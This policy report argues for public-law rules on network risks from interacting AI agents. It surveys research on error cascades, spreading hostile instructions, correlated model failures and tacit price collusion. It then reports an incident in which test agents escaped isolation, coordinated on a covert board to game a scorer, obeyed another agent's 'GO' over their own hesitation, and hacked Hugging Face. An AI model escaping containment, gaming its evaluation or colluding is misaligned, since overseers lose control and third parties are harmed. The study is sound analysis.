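# Regulating network risks from advanced AI through public law

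## What are network risks from AI, and what would a public law framework be?

Network risks from AI arise from connections or similarities among AI systems, and nobody can find them by testing one system alone. Suppose a medical wholesaler runs an AI agent that answers stock enquiries. The agent misreads a line in a warehouse file and reports 4,000 infusion pumps ready to ship, when the warehouse holds 400. Within seconds, a hospital group's AI purchasing agent accepts the figure, cancels a standing order with another supplier and pays a deposit. Weeks later, the hospitals run short of pumps.

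Nobody attacked either company. The wholesaler's agent may make fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaced, and the purchasing agent did roughly what the hospital group bought it to do. The misread line became a shortage because it was passed in a message from one company to another, and neither company could see both ends of the exchange. The policy question is whether the state should address this sort of harm with binding rules made in advance, or leave it to contracts, lawsuits and the companies' own caution.

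The Agent2Agent protocol already standardises how AI agents communicate, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that groups of agents are beginning to operate across organisational boundaries. In Britain, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four regulators work together, has considered agents that compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously. The forum's *The Future of Agentic AI* warns that users may struggle to follow what these agents do.

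*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, draws on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. As of mid-2026, it had found no company deliberately connecting different agents across several of its own business functions. Customer-facing agents mostly do narrow tasks under strict limits. However, agents do interact without anyone planning it, through shared documents, calendars and code, and consumers' own agents have started to appear as "users" of company services. The study is a snapshot of selected firms in a fast-moving market, but it means that a law on network risks would, for now, partly address future developments.

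### Agents, nodes and connections

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, buying goods or messaging other systems. Most new agents run on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the result returns to the model as input for the next step. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, so the agent can act in ways the user didn't expect. The hospital group told its agent to keep pumps in stock at a good price, but never told it to cancel the standing order.

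In network science, a network is a set of nodes, such as people, organisations or resources, and the connections between them (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025). Connections can be channels of communication, exchanges of goods and services, or dependencies on the same infrastructure. In the pump case, the agents, the companies and the warehouse are nodes, and the message and the deposit are connections.

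A cascade is a failure or error that passes from one system to the next, and cascades happened before AI. In *A Networks-of-Networks Perspective on AI Policy*, the legal scholar Shur-Ofry describes the Italian blackout of September 2003, when a power failure knocked out the internet-based system that supervised the power grid. Losing that system made the power failure worse.

Network risk also covers systems that never exchange a message. Suppose forty hospital groups run purchasing agents on the same model, and it misreads a new invoice format, so all forty agents go wrong on the same morning. This is a correlated failure, in which many systems fail at the same time because they share a model, a supplier or training data. Hammond and colleagues use a broad definition, under which the shared model is itself a node that all forty agents depend on. Reid and colleagues define a link more narrowly,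 as a channel through which one agent affects another, so the forty agents need not be linked. The choice of definition matters for drafting laws, because a rule about messages between agents would not cover the hospital groups in this example.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the two routes separately. One part of the model is a common shock, which puts every exposed agent in bad conditions at once. Another part describes influence. An agent can place content in front of c′ other agents on average, and each agent that receives the content acts on it with probability p, so a message from one agent would lead an average of c′ × p others to act. For the forty hospitals, c′ is zero, so all the harm comes from the shock.

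### How network risk differs from misuse and from model failure

Network risks differ from misuse and from the failure of a single model, as two variations on the pump case show. If a fraudster instructed the wholesaler's agent to overstate its stock, that would be misuse of one system, and the remedies would be better safeguards on that system and prosecution of the fraudster. If the agent misread one stock file in five, the model would not be good enough for the job, and an ordinary test before release would reveal it. In the original case, the wholesaler could have tested its agent thoroughly and found a tolerable error rate without learning how the hospital group's agent would respond to an error. Hammond and colleagues similarly observe that a system may work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally.

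Network risks overlap with single-model failures and with misuse. The misread line was a small failure of one model, and an attacker can use the links between agents to spread a malicious instruction. A workable test is to ask how much of the harm would remain without the connection or similarity between systems. Without the message to the hospital group, the wrong figure would have stayed in one company's records until somebody noticed it. Hammond and colleagues argue that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents overlooks correlated and compounding failures. The pump case supports their argument, because neither "misuse" nor "accident" describes it well.

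### Neighbouring terms

Researchers have not settled on a name for these risks. *Multi-agent risk*, the term that Hammond and colleagues use, is wider. It takes in agents that fail to coordinate although they share a goal, agents whose goals conflict, and agents that collude where people want them to compete. "Network effects" is one of seven conditions that, on their account, make such failures likelier: small changes in the agents or in the pattern of connections can change the behaviour of the whole group. (Economists use the same phrase for something else, the way a service gains value as more people join it.)

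The term *systemic risk* comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, 2025). More loosely, it is the risk that a failure disrupts a whole system, though the EU AI Act ties the term to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models (CERNAI policy brief, 2026). A network failure need not be systemic. For example, one hospital group can run short of pumps while the health system keeps working. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the danger of everyone relying on a single model from the danger of several models failing together, and adds the risks of building AI into large platforms and public institutions. *Structural risk*, a concept Kilian develops in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), is broader still and concerns the effects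 of rapid AI adoption on society, politics and the economy.

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) distinguishes two control problems. In the classic one, a single superintelligent machine outthinks the people who are supposed to control it. The second is the "AI megasystem" control problem, which she traces to her work with Kyle Kilian in 2023. A megasystem consists of many AI services from different and often competing organisations, and their interaction produces behaviour that nobody designed. Each developer may understand its own product fairly well, but Schneider compares this to studying a single bird to explain a flock. No company or government owns all the services, so none has the capacity or the authority to control the whole.

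She adds that a single app can belong to several AI networks at once, each of which does something different with its data, so even specialists may be unable to determine where a network begins and ends. That would make it hard for a regulator to inspect one.

Schneider's bolder claims go well past her evidence. She expects AI services to organise themselves into alliances and warring factions, and perhaps to merge into something far more intelligent than any one of them. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which teams of agents playing hide-and-seek learned to hoard objects, though she acknowledges that this was a closed game. She told the interviewer Eric Markowitz that loss of control over a megasystem was far more plausible than a single AI going rogue, and harder to monitor because there is no single culprit. The comparison of probabilities is a judgement, and she gave no estimate to support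 it. But the part of her argument that matters for law does not depend on superintelligence or factions. The pump shortage, too, arose between two organisations, neither of which had authority over the other's agent.

Vague definitions are a practical problem for legislators. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that defining agentic AI is itself serious legal work, because a law that misdescribes its subject will impose duties aimed at the wrong features. The science offers limited help so far. Darius and colleagues offer only working definitions and say that research on the systemic risks of interacting AI is just beginning.

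### Kinds of law

Private law governs relations between private parties. The hospital group might sue the wholesaler for breach of contract. A patient harmed by the shortage has no contract with the wholesaler and would have to rely on tort, the law of compensation for harm. Public law governs what the state may require and how its agencies act. Under public law, a health ministry could order hospitals to have a person confirm any large stock figure before cancelling a supplier, even if no one had yet suffered a loss.

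That order would also be an *ex ante* rule, a duty that applies before any harm, whereas liability is *ex post* and applies afterwards. Both private and public law can take either form. A hospital group can write a checking duty into a contract (private, but ex ante), and a state can fine a company for a shortage that it caused (public, but ex post). Regulation usually combines the two. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe it as specifying how people should carry out an activity and punishing those who fail to avoid the harm. They think that autonomous AI makes both difficult, because it is hard to prescribe how to run a system whose actions nobody can predict and hard to justify a penalty for something that nobody could foresee. Supporters of ex ante rules therefore cannot assume that these rules avoid the problems of lawsuits just because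 they apply earlier.

Public rules differ in force as well as timing. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation, in the usual sense of the word, is a more detailed binding rule that a minister or an agency makes under powers that a statute grants. (The European Union uses the word differently: an EU "regulation", such as the AI Act, is itself legislation and does the work of a statute.)

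A technical standard sets out specifications that engineers can follow and inspectors can check. Companies may ignore it unless a law or contract gives it force. Under the AI Act, a developer of a "high-risk" AI system is presumed to comply with the Act if it follows the Act's standards, once those standards exist, but it may try to show compliance in another way. Industry protocols are also standards, with narrower aims. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the protocols that connect agents were never meant to secure legal consent or attribution. The two agents in the pump case could have exchanged their messages without a technical fault, and a court would still have to work out whether anyone had authorised the cancellation.

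A company breaks no law by disregarding voluntary guidance. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts the United States, which has relied on such guidance to manage AI risk, with the EU and its ex ante controls. But Reed and colleagues observe that regulators' enforcement policies often promise or imply leniency to a firm that followed the guidance, and such a firm may only have to put matters right for the future. A prudent firm will therefore treat the guidance almost as a rule.

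### The proposal in general form

Under a public law framework for network risks, a legislature would pass a statute that explicitly requires companies to guard against harm from interacting or similar AI systems before it happens. Binding standards under the statute would make that general duty specific enough to check. A public body would oversee compliance and have a view across companies that no single company has.

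The main argument for compulsion is that private actors left to themselves will tend to neglect collective action problems, and Hammond and colleagues regard many multi-agent risks as problems of this kind. In the pump case, the wholesaler would pay for a second check of its stock figures, but much of the benefit would go to hospitals. Two firms that know each other can settle this by contract, but it is harder when the parties have weaker ties or none. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation fully controls its internal links, that contracts or platform terms can govern links between organisations, and that a link to an unknown agent on the open web may have no governance.

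Both groups of researchers agree that the risk exists, but neither proposes a law to address it. Reid and colleagues identify the gaps and make no policy recommendations. Hammond and colleagues think restrictions on some multi-agent systems could be useful, but do not specify what the restrictions should contain or where they would be feasible.

The overseeing body could be a dedicated regulator, whose main task is to make or enforce rules for AI, or an existing public body. The second option might build on a body like Britain's DRCF, which brings together the authorities for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a summary of the DRCF's paper, notes that one agent can trigger duties under several of these regimes at once and so expose gaps that sector-by-sector regulation was not built to address. Alexander Pascal of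 Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, interviewed in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, resists the idea that AI needs an entirely new policy vocabulary. His view is compatible with binding rules on network risks, because a health or financial regulator could enforce them within its own field.

Critics raise two main objections. The companies that know the most about AI and can spend the most on lobbying may shape the rules to serve their own interests rather than the public's, which is known as regulatory capture. Precaution against consequences that nobody yet understands may also deprive society of the gains from new technology, a tension Bronwyn Howell described in an interview with Pethokoukis, in *Regulating AI*.

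## How can AI systems that each work as intended cause harm together?

The case for public rules on network risks depends on AI systems being able to cause harm together even when each works as intended. This could happen in five ways. Errors can pass from agent to agent, hostile instructions can spread the same way, many systems can fail at once, agents can coordinate without being asked to, and the network's structure can change as agents replace people. Researchers have tested some of these mechanisms far more thoroughly than others.

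Reed and colleagues point out that even within a single product, parts that each work can create a risk when combined. One company builds the model, another adapts it and a third adds software on top. The risk may stay hidden until a customer uses the product.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

An agent often cannot independently check the messages it receives. If it accepts a false statement, it passes that statement to the next agent along with new work that depends on it.

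Hammond and colleagues ran an early demonstration on 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article, and GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote the articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Both models are long outdated, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

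Newer models still introduce errors when they edit a document repeatedly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville had 19 models edit real documents from 52 professional fields and then reverse each edit. For instance, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per spending category, then merge the files back in date order, which should restore the original exactly. After 20 such steps, the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%, but 17 of the models handled Python code without loss. Each step ran in a fresh session, so the procedure resembles passing a document along a line of agents that share a model. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found similar distortion in chains of translation, and adding languages or models often made it worse.

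A short test would have missed much of this. After two steps, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same scores, 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100. After 20 steps, their scores were 48.3 and 64.1.

In these experiments the text decays because each step adds new mistakes. A single mistake can also spread unchanged from one agent to another. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent in a team instructions containing one false statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They repeated this in six widely used software frameworks for building teams of agents. In five of them, every agent ended up repeating the notice or relying on it. Some of these teams had an agent whose job was to review the work.

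In teams where a supervisor agent hands out tasks to workers, the notice reached every agent when the researchers planted it with the supervisor. When they planted it with a worker, the infection rate was about 10% in one framework and 16% in another. A correction had to undo one round of contaminated work if it came at the second step, and nearly four if it came at the sixth. The main experiment probably overstates how easily an ordinary mistake would spread, because the notice was in the first agent's standing instructions, which models tend to treat as authoritative.

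Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found much more resilience, at least when an error reached only one agent. They tested teams built from three Qwen models and organised in six ways on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. When one agent received a factual error, the teams' accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When the same error went into the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. Apparently, a team can withstand a local error while its other members still have the correct information, but has little defence once they don't. This may also explain why the outdated notice spread so far, since the other agents probably had nothing to check it against.

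Better models would not necessarily solve the problem. The largest Qwen model was the most accurate in every arrangement before the researchers introduced errors, yet its teams lost 21 to 33 points when all the agents received the same error. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that scale makes cascades worse because larger models write more persuasive justifications, so the agents that read them defer more readily and correct less. The Qwen results support only the weaker claim that accuracy does not guarantee robustness.

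Connecting agents can also help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis that they could divide into parts, but up to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Errors in the record of the agents' steps multiplied 17.2-fold when the agents worked separately and nobody checked their outputs before combining them, and 4.4-fold when a coordinating agent checked the outputs. Both figures count errors along the way, so the effect on final answers may be much smaller.

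A test of one model can show how often it makes a mistake, but not what the next agent will do with the mistake. Yu and colleagues partly address this by measuring how each agent responds to faulty input and combining the results with a map of which agent passes work to which. They used this to predict which arrangements would be worst affected. Their predicted ranking correlated with the measured one at 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.47 for predictions that ignored the connections. So tests of individual agents are useful, provided the tester also has the map. When the agents belong to different companies, as with the infusion pumps, probably nobody has it.

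### Hostile instructions and the threshold for spread

Attackers can exploit the same channels, and research that Hammond and colleagues review shows that a hostile instruction can spread from one agent to many others through their routine exchanges. Whether such an instruction, or an innocent error, dies out or takes off depends on the same product as in the model of financial agents described earlier, which epidemiologists call R:

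R = contacts per agent × chance of transmission per contact

The calculation below assumes a very large population in which agents contact each other at random. It also assumes that an affected agent passes the content on in only one round, and that no agent is affected twice.

If each agent contacts 20 others, and each contact has a 4% chance of passing on the faulty content, then R = 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. The first agent affects 0.8 others on average, those affect 0.64 more, and so on. The average outbreak therefore reaches 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first.

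If the chance of transmission rises from 4% to 6%, R becomes 1.2. About two outbreaks in three still die out by luck. The others grow until they run short of unaffected agents. They eventually reach a share z of the population, where z = 1 − e^(−1.2z), or about 31%. In a population of a million agents, an increase of two percentage points therefore makes an outbreak of roughly 310,000 possible, when the average outbreak was previously 5.

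Cutting each agent's contacts from 20 to 16 lowers R to 0.96, even if the chance of transmission stays at 6%. Outbreaks then die out after reaching an average of 25 agents.

Testing one model cannot show whether a large outbreak is possible. A developer could test its agent and truthfully report that it ignores faulty content 94% of the time. That rate would prevent a large outbreak if each agent had 16 contacts, but not if each had 20. The number of contacts depends on how thousands of customers use the agent, so it cannot appear in the developer's test results.

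Real networks are not random, and Xie and colleagues use a more general condition for early growth:

βρ > δ

β is the chance that a message leads its recipient to adopt a false statement, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the statement. ρ is the "spectral radius" of the table of connections, which measures how much the pattern of links lets influence build up. If every agent has the same number of contacts, ρ is that number. The worked example is the case where δ equals 1, because each agent spreads the content for a single round.

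Xie and colleagues fitted their preferred version of the model to the teams in their experiments and estimated δ at between 0 and 0.025 per round, which means that agents almost never abandoned the false notice once they had adopted it. With so little correction, a group of agents can cross the threshold even if the links between them are few or weak.

### Many systems failing at once

AI systems can have correlated failures without communicating with each other. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance in any month that their AI system fails, an average of 10 systems will fail each month. The way firms obtain their AI doesn't change that average, but it greatly affects the chance of a disaster.

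| How the firms obtain their AI | Expected failures per month | Chance that at least 100 firms fail together | Chance that at least 500 firms fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm's system fails independently | 10 | negligible | negligible |
| Ten equally used providers | 10 | 9.6% | 2.4 in 100 million |
| One shared model | 10 | 1% | 1% |

The second row assumes that the ten providers fail independently of each other and that when a provider fails, all 100 of its customers fail too. For half the firms to fail together, at least five providers must fail in the same month. With one shared model, either every firm fails or none does. Over ten years, a 1% monthly chance of failure means a 70% chance of at least one month in which all 1,000 firms fail.

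An inspector who visited any one of these firms would find a 1% risk in all three cases. The table also shows that having ten providers makes a total collapse very unlikely, but makes a failure that hits 100 firms more common than with a single shared model.

The 2.4 in 100 million figure rises sharply if the providers' failures are even partly linked. Suppose a tenth of each provider's risk comes from a flaw that all ten share. Each provider still has a 1% chance of failure, but the chance that at least half fail together rises to about 0.1%, some 40,000 times higher. The protection from having several providers therefore depends almost entirely on whether their models fail independently.

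The evidence suggests that different AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even when those models came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern holds, the models on the market may make increasingly similar errors as they become more accurate.

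Two models with nothing in common can still give the same wrong answer if the question makes that answer tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other models to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were, and counted only agreement beyond that level. Excess agreement remained across the range of pairs. It was about half as large among the pairs whose writing differed most in its underlying patterns, as measured by a file-compression method. Differences in the meaning of what two models wrote had almost no effect on average excess agreement. A buyer therefore cannot find a genuine backup by checking that a model's answers read differently.

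Voting among models is a common safeguard, and correlated errors weaken it. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 real models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Weak models outvoting strong ones may explain part of the shortfall, but when models failed they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The models' confidence does not expose these shared mistakes either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, although the comparison covered only 46 questions and the overlap was not statistically significant.

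Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. With 20 firms that each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. This comparison overstates the effect of using language models, because 20 careful human recruiters would also agree about many unsuitable candidates. But the simulation still shows that applying to 20 such firms gives an applicant far fewer than 20 independent chances.

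Human staff share blind spots too, but Reid and colleagues think the scale is new with AI because a company can run many copies of one agent, and a single flaw then appears identically in all of them. They see no equivalent in a workforce of people who think for themselves. Most measurements of shared errors, though, concern answers to exam questions. Researchers know much less about how often agents in use take the same wrong action on the same day.

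### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers collude when they agree to keep prices high. In tacit collusion, they keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects that if it cuts its price, the others will cut theirs. Language-model agents can quickly reach tacit collusion in simulated markets.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises the best-known experiment, run by Fish and colleagues in 2024, in which agents arrived at prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to coordinate. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions altered how far prices rose. The agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war, which is a likely reason for the higher prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a direct test of that explanation, in which researchers inserted reasoning about price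 wars into an agent's plan and reran the market from that point. Prices were significantly higher with the inserted text.

Later experiments covered newer models. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), identical agents that valued future profits raised prices by 22% when they ran on DeepSeek-R1 and by 57% on a more recent closed model. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) tested nine model families in markets with two sellers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in more than 98% of rounds. Under one set of instructions, Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, sold below cost most of the time.

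*Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that mixing different models does not reliably stop AI agents from colluding. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that two agents of different sizes could settle into leader and follower roles, in which the larger one set a high price and the smaller one stayed close to it.

These results depend on the set-up, so collusion is not a fixed property of the models. The closed model's prices rose by 57% with patient agents but fell by 29% with short-sighted ones, and GPT-5's most collusive episodes became less severe when its instructions stressed competition. But telling an agent to maximise long-run profit is an ordinary commercial instruction, and prices rose under instructions of that kind.

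A developer that tests a pricing agent alone will see it set sensible prices and follow its instructions. The harm to customers comes from how two sellers respond to each other over many rounds. Testing the agent against a copy of itself would reveal some of this harm, but the results for mixed markets mean the developer would also need to test it against its competitors' agents.

Unplanned coordination can cause volatile prices, not only high ones. Darius and colleagues describe a scenario in which trading agents in an electricity market follow one another and make prices volatile. They constructed it from existing research and did not observe it in a working grid, so it shows what to look for but is little evidence of how likely it is.

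### Networks that change shape as agents replace people

So far this section has treated the network as fixed, but Hammond and colleagues expect it to change. Software is easy to copy, so a network of agents can be much larger than a network of people. Agents also act faster, and a general-purpose agent can deal with many more kinds of counterparty. Agents may also come to deal with other agents rather than people, because other agents are always available, reply at once and cost less.

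An error can spread through a network when R, the average number of further errors each error causes, exceeds 1. Suppose a purchasing clerk consults five suppliers, and each contact has a 6% chance of passing on a faulty figure. R is then 5 × 0.06 = 0.3, and errors die out almost immediately. If an equally careful AI agent replaces her and consults 20 suppliers, R rises to 1.2. Errors can now spread even though no node has become less reliable, because consulting a supplier takes less effort and the agent consults more of them.

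Researchers call a sudden change in the behaviour of a whole network a phase transition. In the simple model, the change is steep but not quite a jump. If the chance of transmission is 6%, a large outbreak is impossible with 16 contacts per agent, but with 17 an outbreak can reach about 4% of agents. That share rises to 31% with 20 contacts and 73% with 30. A company that adds a few connections each quarter would see nothing unusual for a long time.

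Rewiring can also concentrate the network. If most agents prefer the same few partners, those partners become hubs. An error at a hub spreads much further than one at the edge, as the experiment with the outdated notice showed. Hammond and colleagues add that an update by a model developer could accidentally connect or disconnect a vast number of agents and applications at once.

There is less direct evidence for rewiring than for the other mechanisms. Hammond and colleagues mention an online forum where bots meant to enrich the discussion instead talked to each other and sidelined the human members. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites work by Papachristou and Yuan (2025), in which language models forming networks preferred to link to models like themselves. This anecdote and laboratory result make rewiring plausible, but they don't show how fast it is happening in commerce. A test before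 release could not measure that either, because the pattern of links forms after release, through the separate choices of many users.

### Do simulations tell us anything about deployed agents?

Most of this evidence comes from artificial settings, which is a fair reason for scepticism. A simulated market with two sellers has no new entrants, no angry customers and no purchasing manager who notices rising prices. Laban and colleagues ask readers to interpret their scores in light of the experimental setting, and they describe the software through which their models used tools as basic. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to make a simulation faithful enough to predict the real world but simple enough to run and analyse. They think simulating a large population of the most advanced agents would cost too much.

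Current business practice strengthens the objection. Reid and colleagues found that companies still rarely connect agents by design. Some customer-facing systems run several agents in stages, but one agent typically hands the whole case to the next, with all its context, and often only one agent is active at a time. The misunderstandings that researchers deliberately provoke in experiments are therefore unlikely in these systems.

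Many of these studies no longer rely on simplified agents. Older simulations used a few lines of code to represent each agent, but the recent experiments use real language models, including commercial ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Xie and colleagues ran theirs in frameworks that developers use to build products. The environments are still artificial. Reid and colleagues also cite some evidence from practice, an empirical study of failures in multi-agent systems that traced roughly one in three to poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification.

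The argument about correlated failure also depends less on simulation than the others do. It requires only that many firms rely on the same few models and that the models' errors overlap, and researchers have measured this overlap directly.

The experiments are better at ranking arrangements of agents than at predicting the size of effects. The statistical model that Kim, Gu and colleagues built explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, yet it picks the best team structure in 87% of new cases. Yu and colleagues report the same pattern across ten subject areas, where their predicted rankings were mostly sound but the predicted effect sizes were sometimes far off. A regulator could reasonably use such results to conclude that a checked hand-off is safer than an unchecked one, or that a flaw in a shared input deserves more attention than a flaw in one agent, but estimating how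 many serious failures to expect in a year would require records of real incidents.

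## What harm have networks of AI systems caused so far?

Networks of AI agents have caused mostly limited harm so far. Older, simpler automation provides the clearest evidence of harm across whole markets. The best-documented cases of 2026 involving AI agents began in safety tests. In the most thoroughly investigated case involving modern agents, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

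### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents turned an internal service into a message board while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they all installed software from the same internal service.

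The first known message dates from 12 May, during training. Later that month, an internal team noticed messages and internet access that was forbidden. On 4 July, heavy agent traffic brought the service down. The leaders who handled the repair didn't know about the message board, and the rebuild accidentally erased it.

OpenAI then resumed its tests, and on 8 July an agent stuck on its task started a new board and asked for help. Two days later another agent posted working Hugging Face credentials. On 11 July agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers and spread through several of its internal systems before the company cut them off on 13 July. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

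Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. According to Jacobs's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't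 suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, the chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. He wanted it for research on cyber defence, so the figure is not an estimate of the loss.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

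The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer never made that check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

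OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver. Hugging Face's investigators also thought the intruder wanted the test's answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR's explanation is probably better for the final attack, because it is based on about 1,300 transcripts and explains why agents that already had the flag kept going. OpenAI also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, so the two explanations differ partly in emphasis.

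METR's evidence also has weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Agents running on that model had joined the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). METR stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI was forthcoming with staff and data.

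Nobody outside OpenAI knows how unusual the episode was. California, which is suing the company over the episode, alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control but had publicly reported only 27. No court has tested that claim, and the losses of control were not necessarily all successful attacks.

### Was it a network effect or one developer's failure?

Jacobs reports that some security researchers blamed a badly isolated test environment, and OpenAI's findings largely support them. The company had systems that monitor agents' reasoning but did not run them on this test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT made the agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

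The connections between agents made the attack much larger. One agent found the credentials, another reproduced a way into the servers and posted it, and hundreds then used it. METR judges that the group reached several technical milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In some experiments, agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. METR finds it hard to say how much of this coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

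Messages from other agents also changed what individual agents did. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Agents showed the same weakness in the experiment with the outdated notice. The influence was strong but not uniform, since some agents refused to take part.

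The agents' similarity also mattered, since about 95% of them ran on a single internal model. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Many copies of one model were therefore stuck on the same kind of problem at the same time, and many tried to cheat in similar ways. Testing one copy on one solvable task would have revealed little of this behavior.

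Hugging Face then faced a correlated failure in the tools it needed for its defence. It tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines. This failure caused at most a delay, but other victims might not have a second model ready.

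The break-in was thus one developer's containment failure, and a network effect greatly enlarged it. Better isolation and monitoring at OpenAI would probably have prevented it, so the case only weakly supports rules on links between companies. It is stronger evidence that agents can build a network nobody designed, using a channel that exists for another purpose.

### Two precedents from simpler automation

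In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading programs belonging to many firms drove down American share prices within minutes. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one large sale triggered the crash. An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The firm set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

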